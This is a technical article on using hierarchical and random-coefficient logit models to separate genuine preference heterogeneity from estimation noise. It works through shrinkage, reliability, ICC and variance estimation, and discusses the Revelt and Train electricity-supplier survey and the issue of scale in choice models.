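# Separating real differences in people's preferences from estimation noise with hierarchical models

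## How people's differences and estimation noise mix in inferred rewards

Preference inference uses people's behaviour to work out what they want. An analyst might observe households choosing electricity suppliers, drivers choosing routes or laboratory volunteers choosing between two gambles, then look for the weights on price, time or risk that best explain those choices. Economists usually do this with surveys and purchase records. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour in a problem where each decision affects the next. The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour provides the evidence.

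Most studies have many demonstrators, and fitting each one separately gives a different set of weights for each person. Part of that spread is preference heterogeneity, the real differences in the weights people put on outcomes. The rest is estimation noise, the error in one person's estimated weights that comes from having few, partly random choices. A list of estimates does not show how much of the spread comes from each source. A company that mistakes noise for heterogeneity may design tariffs for customer groups that do not exist, and a developer who makes the opposite mistake may train one reward model for people who disagree.

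Hierarchical models are the usual way to separate real differences between people from estimation noise. They estimate each person's weights together with the population distribution, which is the distribution of true weights across people, with a mean and a between-person variance. Most of what goes right or wrong in practice follows from a few lines of algebra.

### From choices to weights

Nearly all of this work rests on one rule for turning values into choices. If option a has value Q(a) for the demonstrator, then the probability of choosing it is

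P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all available options b. Economists call this the logit rule and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. The number σ sets how random the choices are. With σ near zero the demonstrator almost always takes the best option, and with a very large σ every option becomes about equally likely. In a one-off choice, Q(a) is typically a weighted sum of the option's attributes, such as price and travel time, and the weights are what the analyst wants. In a sequential problem Q(a) also includes the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

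*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that they derived the softmax, or logit, rule from different assumptions. Economists assume that each option carries some extra value that the chooser sees and the analyst does not. If this extra value has a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value), the logit formula follows exactly. One influential version of IRL instead starts from the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrator's average features, such as the amount of motorway driven and the number of left turns. The solution is again softmax, and its weights are the maximum-likelihood weights. Both approaches therefore fit the same likelihood, so the choice between them hardly matters for telling differences from noise.

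Under this rule, choices reveal only differences in value between options, so adding a constant to every option's value does not change the predicted choices. One-off choices also reveal only the ratio of the weights to σ, so a demonstrator who chooses more haphazardly looks the same as one who cares less (the problem of scale).

We can also use the rule to calculate how much noise to expect. Suppose one of two options has 0.5 units more of a desirable attribute, and σ is 1. A person whose true weight on the attribute is 0 chooses the option with more of it half the time, while a person whose true weight is 1 chooses it 62 per cent of the time. Over sixteen choices, that is an average of eight times against ten, which is too small a difference to tell the two people apart reliably. By standard likelihood theory, the error variance of the estimated weight is roughly 1/(n x² p(1−p)), where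 n is the number of choices, x the difference in the attribute and p the choice probability. With n = 16, x = 0.5 and p near one half, the error variance is about 1. Halving the standard error would require increasing the number of choices from sixteen to sixty-four.

Pooling everyone's trips can make estimation noise negligible for the average preference. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL system for Google Maps that estimated a route preference function from 110 million trips. But an estimate for one traveller with twenty trips is still noisy, and measuring how travellers differ depends on how much data there is for each of them.

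### Splitting the spread

Write each person's estimate as

estimate = true weight + error.

If the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true weights, the variances add. Call the between-person variance V and the error variance E. The variance that the analyst observes across people is then V + E. Reliability is the share of it that is real:

reliability = V / (V + E).

This definition comes from classical test theory, psychologists' theory of measurement error. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* (Katahira, Oba and Toyama, 2024) applies it to the parameters of choice and learning models.

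Now suppose the analyst knows the population mean m as well as V and E, and wants the best guess of one person's true weight. The raw estimate is a poor guess when E is large, since an extreme estimate probably owes some of its extremity to luck. A better one comes from regressing true weights on estimates. The covariance between the two is V and the variance of the estimates is V + E, so the slope is λ = V/(V + E), and the guess is

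λ × estimate + (1 − λ) × m.

This is the conditional mean, a person's expected weight given that person's choices and the population distribution. The pull towards m is called shrinkage. It is stronger when the estimate's precision (the inverse of its error variance) is lower. If E is the same for everyone, the shrinkage factor λ is the reliability. Derivations of the formula often assume that both weights and errors are normally distributed, but Hull and Kolesár (2026) point out in *Shrink Responsibly* that the regression argument needs only the means and variances. Without normality, the result is still the best guess among those that are linear in the estimate.

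Some uncertainty about each person remains after shrinking. In the normal case its variance, the posterior variance, is (1 − λ) × V.

Suppose V = 1 and E = 1, which is about what sixteen choices per person would give in the example above. The raw estimates then have variance 2, twice the true variance. Reliability is 0.5, so shrinkage halves everyone's distance from the mean, which divides the variance by four. The conditional means therefore have variance 0.5, half the true variance. So the raw estimates exaggerate the diversity of tastes, while the conditional means understate it because they leave out the remaining uncertainty about each person. That uncertainty has variance 0.5, and adding it to the variance of the conditional means gives the true variance of 1.

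This shortfall occurs in two-stage hierarchical models generally. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) gives the result as the Ghosh-Louis theorem, which states that conditional means are less spread out than the true values are expected to be under the model. A histogram of conditional means is therefore the wrong way to show how much people differ, although it is the plot that software most readily produces.

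Hull and Kolesár give all three numbers for a real case. Their units are schools instead of people, and they measure how much a school raises its pupils' test scores, but the algebra is the same. Across 172 grades in the elementary schools of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, the raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and the shrunken estimates had a standard deviation of 0.097. After removing the noise, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.109. They recommend this last figure for describing how much schools differ, and it has to be computed separately because it is not the standard deviation of either set of estimates. This case was favourable, with an average shrinkage factor of about 0.81, and the problem is much worse for demonstrators with sixteen choices each.

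Estimates would vary even if people had identical preferences. Suppose a hundred demonstrators all have a true weight of exactly 1 and each face the same sixteen choices. Under the logit rule, about ten of them will happen to take the poorer option more often than the richer one, so their estimated weights will be negative. About twenty-two will take the richer option twelve times or more and get an estimate over twice the true value. An analyst who sorted these people into haters, moderates and enthusiasts would be grouping them by noise alone. The correct V is 0, so the correct λ is also 0, and a hierarchical model with the right V would estimate everyone's weight as the population mean.

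| Variance of | People differ (V = 1, E = 1) | People are identical (V = 0, E = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True weights | 1 | 0 |
| Raw estimates | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional means | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remaining uncertainty about each person | 0.5 | 0 |

Shrunken estimates misstate the spread of preferences, but they are more accurate on average for individuals. In the example with V = 1, shrinking cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. Hull and Kolesár calculate that the raw estimate is still better for anyone whose true value lies more than √(2 + E/V) standard deviations from the mean. When V = E, that threshold is 1.73 standard deviations, and about 8 per cent of a normal population lies beyond it. Whether it is acceptable to lose accuracy about these people, who have the most unusual tastes, depends on what the estimates are for. It seems fine for forecasting total demand, but much less so when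 the goal is to identify them.

### What equal shrinkage leaves alone

When every estimate has the same error variance, each person's conditional mean is the same linear function of their raw estimate. This rescaling leaves correlations and the ranking of people unchanged, so in this case a hierarchical model cannot make individual differences more reproducible.

Katahira and colleagues show this with a simple Gaussian model of two test sessions, in which each person's true parameter stays fixed and V is 1. The correlation between the two sessions' estimates is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 if everyone has a standard error of 2, and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 if everyone has a standard error of 0.5. No amount of shrinkage changes either correlation, because shrinkage affects the correlation only when some people's estimates are more precise than others'.

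Correlations with outside variables follow a similar rule. Suppose a researcher relates estimated risk aversion to a score on an anxiety questionnaire. Estimation noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the reliability, as Katahira and colleagues explain. At a reliability of 0.5 the multiplier is 0.71, so a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.42. Shrinking all the estimates equally beforehand does not correct this. The remedies are to collect more choices per person or to use a model that estimates the correlation between the true values directly.

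### Measuring people twice

Separating V from E requires some knowledge of E. One source is the fitted model, which gives a standard error for each person. Another is repeated measurement of the same people, which shows how much their results change. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from these repeated measurements.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a sum of four parts. A person's score in a given session equals the population mean, plus that person's own deviation from it, plus a shift common to everyone in that session, plus noise. The deviations have variance V and the noise has variance E. Let S be the variance of the session shifts. Two versions of the ICC then differ only in whether the shifts count as error:

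consistency ICC = V / (V + E)

agreement ICC = V / (V + S + E)

If everybody takes somewhat bigger risks the second time because the task has become familiar, the shift lowers the agreement form but not the consistency form. With V = 1, E = 1 and S = 0.5, the consistency form is 0.5 and the agreement form is 0.4. The consistency form is enough for a researcher who cares only about who is more risk-averse than whom, but one who wants each person's number to hold from one month to the next needs the agreement form. Liljequist and colleagues advise routinely calculating both, since a clear gap between them is a sign that sessions shifted.

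The calculation uses mean squares from an analysis of variance. With k sessions, the mean square between people estimates kV + E, and the residual mean square estimates E. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by k gives an estimate of V. For example, with two sessions, a between-people mean square of 3 and a residual mean square of 1 give an estimate of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for V and a consistency ICC of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

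A person's true weights may change between sessions, with mood or tiredness, and Katahira and colleagues stress that neither form of the ICC can distinguish such change from estimation error. A low ICC may mean that sixteen choices were too few, or that they were plenty and the person had changed. More trials help in the first case but do little in the second. Shrinkage can also lower the consistency ICC. If a separate hierarchical model for each session shrinks one session's estimates more than the other's, the two sets end up on different scales, and that alone brings the consistency ICC below the ordinary correlation.

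A single session is also enough to estimate reliability. Arslan (2024), in *The reliability of multilevel parameters in Bayesian regressions*, computes it as 1 minus the average posterior variance divided by V. In the worked example this is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, the same answer as before. Arslan later found that this measure was already called empirical reliability and had a reference from 2003. The post applies it to a simulated diary study of 300 people with about fourteen days of data each. Reliability was 0.84 for people's average levels, 0.52 for their day-to-day variability, and 0.18 for their slopes, meaning how strongly each person responds to some daily event.

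The slopes are the parameters most similar to preference weights, since a weight also describes a response to something that varies. Arslan's simulation included real differences in slope, so the 0.18 reflects limited data about people who do differ. Reliability depends on the parameter and the amount of data used to measure it, so good reliability for one parameter is little evidence of good reliability for another in the same model.

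### Estimating the between-person variance

So far we have assumed that V is known. In practice it is the hardest number to estimate, and everything else depends on it. An estimate that is too small shrinks away real differences between people, while one that is too large causes noise to be mistaken for differences in preference.

The most direct method, which statisticians call the method of moments, is to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the raw estimates across people. Hull and Kolesár obtain their 0.109 this way. The result can be negative, because the estimates may by chance be less spread out than their standard errors imply. Liljequist and colleagues note that the ICC can also be negative by chance in small samples, even though the quantity it estimates cannot be below zero. A shrinkage factor computed from such a sample can be negative too, which would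 move people's estimates to the other side of the mean. The usual fix, described in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024), is to replace a negative result with zero, which shrinks everyone's estimate all the way to the mean.

These examples assume normal errors with a known variance of 1. With ten demonstrators and a true V of 1, subtraction yields zero or less about one time in eight. With ten identical demonstrators, it yields a positive V about 44 per cent of the time. A zero from ten people is therefore only weak evidence that they are alike, and a positive value is even weaker evidence that they differ. Adding people helps a great deal when each person's data are good, but less when the data are poor. For example, with a hundred demonstrators and a true V one tenth of the error variance, more than a quarter of samples still give zero or less.

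The second method, marginal likelihood, is the natural one for choice data. For any candidate mean and variance of the population, the analyst computes how probable one person's choices are, averaged over all the weights that such a person might have. Multiplying these probabilities across people gives the candidate's likelihood, and the analyst keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood. This method works directly on the choices and does not need a usable estimate for each person first, which helps when someone chose the same way every time and their separate estimate is infinite. But it can still estimate the variance as zero. In the simple normal case, it gives practically the same number as subtraction, and exactly zero where subtraction would give a negative number. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters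 in Multilevel Models*, report that zero estimates arise often, especially with few groups (in preference data, each person is a group).

Such a zero estimate of V is misleading because fixing V at zero removes from the output all differences between people and all uncertainty about how far each person is from the mean. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) makes the more general point that plugging in a variance estimate of zero understates uncertainty.

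The third method is Bayesian. The analyst puts a prior distribution on V, or on its square root, and averages over all the values that remain plausible after seeing the data, instead of relying on a single estimate. With little data, the result depends on the prior, and Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why this dependence can be so strong. As V goes to zero, the likelihood approaches a positive value. No dataset can therefore exclude a V of zero, and a prior with enough weight near zero will always dominate the result.

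Gelman uses the example of eight experiments on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, one per school. With a uniform prior on the between-school standard deviation, values from zero to about 20 points remained plausible, and larger values were possible but unlikely. Gelman then tried two inverse-gamma priors, which researchers had widely used because they seemed to assume little. Both strongly constrained the result, and one that Gelman describes in detail gave smaller differences between schools and more shrinkage. With only four or five groups, the uniform prior tends to err in the other direction, overestimating the standard deviation and shrinking too little. For small numbers of groups, Gelman suggests a half-t prior, which is broad but discourages absurdly large values.

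Adding more groups does not fully solve the problem, because the prior also matters when real differences are a small share of the total variance. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019) reports simulations in which group differences made up a tenth of the variance. The posterior depended heavily on the prior and put almost no weight on the maximum-likelihood value of 0.1, which was also the true value. According to *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025), a prior that seems vague on one measurement scale can also be quite informative on another. Preference weights are especially sensitive to this, because a weight per euro is a hundred times the equivalent weight per cent, and its variance is ten thousand times as large. An analyst who changes the currency unit but keeps the default prior may therefore estimate a different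 amount of variation in people's preferences from the same choices.

As a compromise, Chung and colleagues propose a mild penalty, equivalent to a weak prior, that keeps the estimate of V above zero. The same family of priors appears in a post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), where their appeal is that the estimate can come as close to zero as the data suggest without reaching it. Chung and colleagues intend the penalty for cases in which a variance of zero is implausible to begin with, which is usually a sensible assumption for tastes. The penalty cannot be used to show that people differ, because it assumes they do. Testing that requires at least refitting the model under several priors, including one that allows V to be zero, and checking whether the differences remain.

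## Household choice of electricity supplier: a random-coefficient logit

By 2000 several American states let households choose their electricity supplier. The Electric Power Research Institute had commissioned a survey in which 361 households compared hypothetical offers. Each household chose among four suppliers 8 to 12 times, with an average of almost 12. The offers differed in price, contract length and whether the supplier was the local utility, another well-known company or an unfamiliar one. Some offers replaced the fixed price with time-of-day rates of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour by day and 5 cents by night, or with seasonal rates of 10 cents in summer, 8 in winter and 6 in spring and autumn.

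Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, used this survey to estimate each household's tastes. Fitting a separate logit to each household would have meant estimating six weights from about eleven choices, so they fitted a hierarchical model called a random-coefficient logit, or mixed logit, in which the weights follow a continuous distribution across households.

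### The likelihood of a sequence of choices

Write β for one household's weights and g(β | θ) for the population distribution, where θ stands for its means and standard deviations. If we knew β, each choice would have an ordinary logit probability L, and the probability of the household's whole sequence of choices y would be the product

P(y | β) = L(y₁ | β) × L(y₂ | β) × … × L(y_T | β).

We do not know β, so we average this product over the population:

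P(y | θ) = ∫ P(y | β) g(β | θ) dβ.

The integral multiplies the choice probabilities before averaging over β because the same household, with the same weights, made all the choices. The integral has no closed form, so Revelt and Train approximated it by simulation. They drew many values of β from the population distribution, computed the product for each draw and took the mean. Maximising this marginal likelihood across households, as in the previous section, gives the estimate of θ.

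Once θ is known, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of one household's weights:

h(β | y, θ) = P(y | β) g(β | θ) / P(y | θ).

The conditional mean is a weighted average of draws of tastes from the population, with each draw weighted by the probability that someone with those tastes would have made this household's choices.

In a toy population, a third of households have a weight of 0 on some attribute, a third have 1 and a third have 2. One household chooses twice between two options, one of which has a unit more of the attribute, and picks that option both times. The three types would pick it in a single choice with probabilities 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, and in both choices with probabilities 0.25, 0.53 and 0.78. Averaging 0, 1 and 2 in proportion to the probabilities for both choices gives this household a conditional mean of 1.34, compared with a population mean of 1. A household that picked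 the other option twice would have a conditional mean of 0.30.

We forecast the next choice in the same way. For someone whose choices we haven't observed, the probability of picking the richer option is 0.70, the average over the three types. For someone who has already picked it once, we divide the probability of picking it both times, 0.52, by the probability of picking it the first time, 0.70, which gives 0.74.

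### How much ten choices reveal

Real customers' tastes can't be observed, so Revelt and Train first tested the method on simulated customers. They built fifty datasets of 300 customers each, with three options per choice. Two of the four weights varied across customers, each with a true mean and standard deviation of 1. They then computed conditional means after different numbers of choices.

| Choices per customer | Standard deviation of conditional means | Share of true variance | Average absolute error |
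| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

The third column is the reliability from the previous section. It equals the square of the second column because the true variance is 1. Revelt and Train also show the full conditional distribution for one customer with ten choices. The remaining variance for that customer is 0.33, and 0.67 and 0.33 sum to the true variance of 1.

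They warn readers against using the ratio of standard deviations to measure how much is known about individuals. A conditional mean can move away from the customer's true weight as well as towards it, and both kinds of movement widen the spread. The ratio is also the square root of the reliability, which is a fraction, so the ratio is always larger than the reliability. With one choice per customer, the conditional means have 41 per cent of the true standard deviation but only 17 per cent of the variance, and the average error is 10 per cent smaller than if we guessed the population mean for everyone. With ten choices the three figures are 82, 67 and 44 per cent. I would quote the reduction in error to anyone who plans to act on individual estimates.

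These figures are also close to a best case, because the calculation used the true population distribution and the simulated customers followed the logit rule exactly.

### The estimates for real households

For the real survey, Revelt and Train held back each household's last choice and fitted four versions of the model to the rest. The versions differed in the assumed shape of the population distribution. All four kept the price weight the same for every household, partly because models in which every weight varies tend to be unstable. A common price weight also makes willingness to pay easy to compute, since dividing any other weight by it gives an answer in cents. But real differences in price sensitivity then show up in the other weights.

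The version with normal distributions gave these results. The last column, calculated from the estimates, is the squared ratio of the two standard deviations.

| Attribute | Mean weight | Standard deviation in the population | Standard deviation of conditional means | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract length, per year | −0.18 | 0.379 | 0.318 | 70% |
| Local utility | 2.10 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 64% |
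| Other well-known company | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 49% |
| Time-of-day rates | −8.29 | 2.57 | 2.27 | 78% |
| Seasonal rates | −8.53 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 64% |

The average household would pay about a fifth of a cent more per kilowatt-hour for a contract one year shorter, and about 2.5 cents more to buy from its local utility instead of an unfamiliar company. The differences between households are far too large to be estimation noise. The standard deviation for contract length, for example, is thirteen times its standard error. But the twelve choices measure some tastes much better than others. For the weight on a well-known company, about half of the estimated variance between households remains as uncertainty about each household's own weight.

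Under the normal population distribution, 31 per cent of households prefer longer contracts, perhaps as insurance against price rises. Counting the households whose conditional mean is above zero would give about 26 per cent, if the conditional means are also roughly normal. This figure is lower because shrinkage pulls the conditional means of some households that like long contracts below zero. A supplier deciding whether to offer a long contract should use the 31 per cent figure.

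Individual profiles are also uncertain. Revelt and Train describe one household with a conditional mean of 0.198 for contract length as a customer who wants a long-term contract. In the version of the model they used for this profile, the remaining uncertainty about a household's contract weight has an average standard deviation of about 0.21. If this household's uncertainty is typical, there is roughly a one in six chance that it prefers short contracts.

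### Predicting the choice held back

The held-back choices provide a direct test of whether the estimated differences are real. If households all had the same tastes and only luck separated their answers, knowing a household's earlier choices would not help to predict its last one. In the best-fitting version of the model, it helped a great deal. The average probability given to the supplier that the household actually chose rose from 0.35, using only the population distribution, to 0.50 with the household's own choices included. (Random guessing among four suppliers would give 0.25.)

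The forecast improved for 260 of the 361 households, by an average of 0.26, and got worse for the other 101, by an average of 0.12. Revelt and Train offer several explanations for the worse forecasts. The survey's designers made each choice situation fairly different from the others, so the earlier answers sometimes gave little information about the trade-off in the last one. The model also omitted attributes that did not matter on average but may have mattered to some households. Some people may have answered erratically. Even a perfect model would do worse for some households by chance.

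This is good evidence that households differed consistently across questions, but weaker evidence that they had lasting preferences. Each household answered all its questions in one sitting, so a mood or a quick rule for getting through the survey would also have carried over from one question to the next.

When Revelt and Train put each household's conditional mean straight into the logit formula, as if it were the true weight, the average probability of the chosen supplier rose further, to 0.55. They suggest that the calculated uncertainty may have been too large, or that the curvature of the logit formula produced the difference. Overconfident forecasts can also raise this average. Suppose someone picks an option 60 per cent of the time. A forecast of 0.6 gives the actual choice an average probability of 0.52, while a forecast of 1 gives it 0.6. The higher figure therefore does not justify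 ignoring the uncertainty about a household's weights. A better measure is the log score, which averages the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice and is highest, on average, when the forecast matches the true probability.

Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, reanalysed data from the same 361 households to test whether the estimation method matters. ("Partworth" is the marketing term for a weight.) They let all six weights, including the one on price, vary across households and correlate with one another. They estimated the model once by maximum simulated likelihood and once by Bayesian simulation. Across households, the two sets of conditional means correlated at 0.975 for price and more highly for every other attribute. The two methods gave the held-back choice average probabilities of 0.629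 and 0.630, and predicted the same supplier for over 96 per cent of households.

The agreement is unsurprising because both methods use the same formula for a household's weights, given the population distribution. They differ only in how they estimate that distribution, and with 361 households the Bayesian prior has little influence. The prior can have a strong influence with eight groups, as the previous section described, so the result does not carry over to small studies. *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017), a replication study, points out that people believed the two methods were similar mainly because of this one dataset.

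Huber and Train's figure of 0.63 is higher than Revelt and Train's 0.55. Both come from putting conditional means into the logit formula for the same households' last choice. The main changes in the model were the varying price weight and the correlations, which suggests that households did differ in their sensitivity to price and that the earlier model could not properly represent this.

Huber and Train see the choice between maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation as largely a matter of convenience. Maximum likelihood becomes much slower when many weights are allowed to correlate, and with some distributions its search can stop before reaching the maximum. Bayesian estimation handles both problems better, but it is harder to adapt to distributions other than the normal. It can also return an estimate for a parameter that the data do not determine, because the prior supplies the missing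 information. An analyst who does not check for this may report the prior as a finding about people.

### Checking the shape of the population distribution

All these results depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of tastes. Revelt and Train check it by averaging the conditional distributions of all the households, which should give back the population distribution if the model is right. This is because multiplying h(β | y, θ) by P(y | θ), the probability of the sequence y, cancels the denominator and leaves P(y | β) g(β | θ). The terms P(y | β) sum to 1 across all possible sequences, so the total is g(β | θ). A mismatch means something is wrong, such as the shape of the distribution, the number of simulation draws or the search for the maximum.

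In the electricity data, the means matched closely when they used the point estimates of the population parameters. The standard deviations matched too, after they added the remaining uncertainty about each household. They took this as a sign that the specification was sound. For the normal version, however, it shows very little. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the population mean to zero gives

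estimated mean = average of the conditional means,

and the same step for the variance makes the standard deviations match as well. A normal model at its maximum will therefore pass this check whatever the true distribution looks like, apart from simulation error. The check can only reveal a problem in features that the fitting did not already force to agree, such as skewness or the thickness of the tails.

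When Revelt and Train allowed for uncertainty in the population parameters, the average conditional mean did differ from the estimated population mean. In the normal version, the two were −9.16 and −8.29 for time-of-day rates, and −9.45 and −8.53 for seasonal rates. The uniform and triangular versions had similar gaps. In a fourth version, which used lognormal distributions for these two weights, both means were about −9. Revelt and Train concluded that the households' choices were moving the estimates away from a badly shaped distribution and towards a better one. They said they did not understand why the gap was absent, or much smaller, with the point estimates. The algebra above explains its absence for the normal version, but not why a gap appears elsewhere.

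The lognormal version improved the log-likelihood by 28 points with the same number of parameters, which is more convincing evidence that the normal shape was wrong. On economic grounds, too, a household should value time-of-day rates of 5 and 11 cents like some fixed price between the two, depending on when it uses power. Under the normal version, about a third of households would value them like a fixed price above 11 cents and another 6 per cent like one below 5 cents. Some households may dislike variable rates for reasons other than the bill, but part of this spread is probably an artefact of the normal curve.

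*Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same averaging identity to estimate the population distribution without choosing its shape in advance. The algorithm starts with a broad guess at that distribution. It computes each person's conditional distribution under the guess, averages these over people to get a new guess, and repeats. Each round simulates people's choices and trains a neural network to recover each simulated person's weights from their choices, so the method also works for models whose likelihood nobody can write down. Shen and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations and unlimited people, a round never worsens the fit to the data.

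They tested it on a survey about digital cameras, in which each person made 16 choices. The model was fitted to between 1 and 12 of a person's choices and then predicted choices 13 to 16, scored by the log of the probability it gave to the option the person actually chose. Separate estimates for each person predicted poorly when there were few choices. The learned population distribution gave the best forecasts with 9 to 12 choices per person, but with few choices, keeping the broad starting guess unchanged worked best.

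That is awkward, because sharing information across people is supposed to help most when each person's data are thin. One possible reason is that the algorithm moves slowly with noisy data. In a normal model with a known mean, a true between-person variance of 1 and a starting guess of 4, four rounds of averaging bring the guess down to 1.24 if each estimate has an error variance of 1, but only to 2.27 if the error variance is 4. Someone who stopped there would report more than double the true variance between people. The neural network's approximations may also have contributed. In five simulated problems where Shen and colleagues knew the true distribution, the learned distribution always beat the fixed guess, but in three it remained far less accurate than the true one.

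### What repeated choices identify

The toy population also shows how repeated choices reveal differences in people's preferences. It can be compared with a second population in which everyone has the same weight of 0.87. If each person chooses once, and one of two options has one more unit of the attribute, 70 per cent of each population pick that option, so the two populations are indistinguishable. If each person faces the same choice twice, 52 per cent of the mixed population pick that option both times, compared with 50 per cent of the uniform population. This small difference arises because, in the mixed population, a person's choices resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.

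One choice per person can also carry information about differences in taste, provided that different people face different trade-offs. When the richer option has three more units of the attribute, 93 per cent of the uniform population choose it but only 82 per cent of the mixed one, because a third of the mixed population do not care about the attribute. Differences in taste therefore flatten the curve that relates choice shares to attributes. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) prove in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that, with unlimited data, choice shares determine the whole distribution of weights without any assumption about its shape, even if product attributes vary only within a small range.

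The proof assumes the logit formula, and its conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If a tenth of respondents ticked boxes at random, the curve would also flatten, and an analyst with one choice per person would mistake this for differences in taste. Repeated choices would make random ticking easier to spot, since those respondents' choices would show no pattern.

Identification also assumes unlimited data, which is unrealistic. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that the identification is "necessarily irregular" for the cumulative distribution of the weights and for its quantiles. Normally, four times as many people halve the error. No estimator of the share of people above a given weight, for example, can reach that rate unless the analyst assumes more about the shape of the distribution.

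The assumed shape of the distribution hardly affects the estimated share of households that prefer longer contracts, which is between 29 and 32 per cent in all four versions of the model. It matters more for the share with a contract weight above 0.5, who would pay more than half a cent extra per kilowatt-hour for each additional year. That share is about 4 per cent in the normal version, about 3 per cent in the triangular version and zero in the uniform version. Revelt and Train note that such differences can matter to suppliers of niche products. Twelve choices from each of 361 households are not enough to establish whether those suppliers have a market.

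### When better fit does not mean better forecasts

Random-coefficient models nearly always fit repeated choices much better than a logit with one set of weights for everyone. *Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) argues that this advantage often disappears when the models predict the choices of new people. A revised version, *Model fit vs prediction performance*, explains the reason more fully.

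In the toy populations, the mixed model gives a probability of 0.52 to a person picking the richer option twice, and the uniform model gives 0.50, so the mixed model fits the pairs better. But both give 0.70 to a stranger's choice. The mixed model fits better only because it captures the resemblance between one person's choices, which doesn't help forecast the choice of someone whose earlier choices haven't been observed.

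Hess and van Cranenburgh measured the two parts of the gain on real data. One dataset covered 11,022 trips by 373 people, who chose among six modes such as car, bus and walking. In the other, 2,147 people in Britain answered six questions about hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. A mixed logit improved the log-likelihood over a logit with common weights by 986 points on the trips and 1,475 on the vaccines. They repeated the comparison with discrete types and with a very flexible distribution, with and without personal characteristics such as age. In all fourteen comparisons, more than 90 per cent of the gain came from the resemblance between choices made by the same person.

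The forecasts for new people were correspondingly disappointing. For the trip data, the mixed logit gave the chosen mode an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the simpler model, and had a slightly worse log score. For the vaccine data, the two models gave the chosen option almost the same average probability, and the mixed logit had a slightly better log score.

Once the forecaster knew some of a person's earlier choices, the mixed logit overtook the simpler model. With a median of 23 earlier trips per person, the mixed logit's average probability for later trips rose from 0.735 to 0.857, while the simpler model, which has nothing to update, stayed at 0.774. For a new person, knowing just three earlier trips raised the mixed logit's average probability for the fourth from 0.725 to 0.815. Likewise, in the electricity study, the whole improvement from 0.35 to 0.50 came from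 using each household's own history. Revelt and Train say that such forecasts are limited to customers whose past choices are known.

The argument has at least one exception. The last vaccine question was the same for everyone and had unusually long waits and high fees. The simpler model predicted that 83 per cent would choose a free vaccine, while the mixed model predicted 72 per cent, which matched the actual share. Differences in taste may therefore matter for predicting how a whole market responds to unfamiliar conditions, although Hess and van Cranenburgh are rightly cautious about a result from a single question.

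Hess and van Cranenburgh's most troubling finding is that the estimated spread of tastes depended heavily on whether they fitted the mixed logit to whole sequences of choices or to choices taken one at a time. If the model were correct, the two fits should give broadly similar distributions, apart from sampling error. In the trip data, the standard deviation of people's general liking for the bus was 2.7 when the model was fitted to each person's sequence and 0.02 when it was fitted to single choices. For rail, the figures were 2.5 and 0.07. Estimates from single choices are noisy, and in simulations they varied a lot even when the model was right, but they rarely fell to nearly zero. Fitting sequences also worsened predictions of single choices by 242 log-likelihood points in the real data, but never by more than about 46 in the simulated data.

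People keep using the same mode of transport, and the model has to attribute this to taste because it contains no other lasting difference between people. Someone who took the bus to work usually takes it home, whatever they think of buses. Schedules and errors in the recorded travel times could have a similar effect. Hess and van Cranenburgh added each person's previous choice to the model, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the resemblance and widened the gap in predicting single choices, so the cause is still unresolved. The distortion also doesn't always exaggerate differences. Fitting whole sequences increased the spread of the weights on travel time but reduced the spread of the weight on cost.

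The electricity survey had no return journeys, and the offers changed with each question. Still, a respondent who always ticked the local utility to finish quickly would give the same answers as one who was deeply loyal to it. More questions of the same kind would shrink the error in that person's estimated weight and make the apparent loyalty seem more certain.

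## Different tastes or different consistency: the dispute over scale

We cannot determine from the electricity survey why some households have larger weights than others. A household with large weights on price, contract length and supplier may care a great deal about all three, or it may just answer more consistently than its neighbours. Only the first is a difference in preference, but both are real differences between people, so both would remain in the estimates even if a hierarchical model removed all the estimation noise.

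### Why choices reveal only a product

Let w stand for a person's tastes and s for scale, which is how consistently that person's choices follow the modelled attributes. In the logit rule s is 1/σ, and we saw earlier that one-off choices reveal only the ratio of the weights to σ. An analyst can therefore estimate only the product

β = s × w.

Analysts often say that they set scale to 1. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is just another way of saying that they estimate the product of scale and the preference coefficients.

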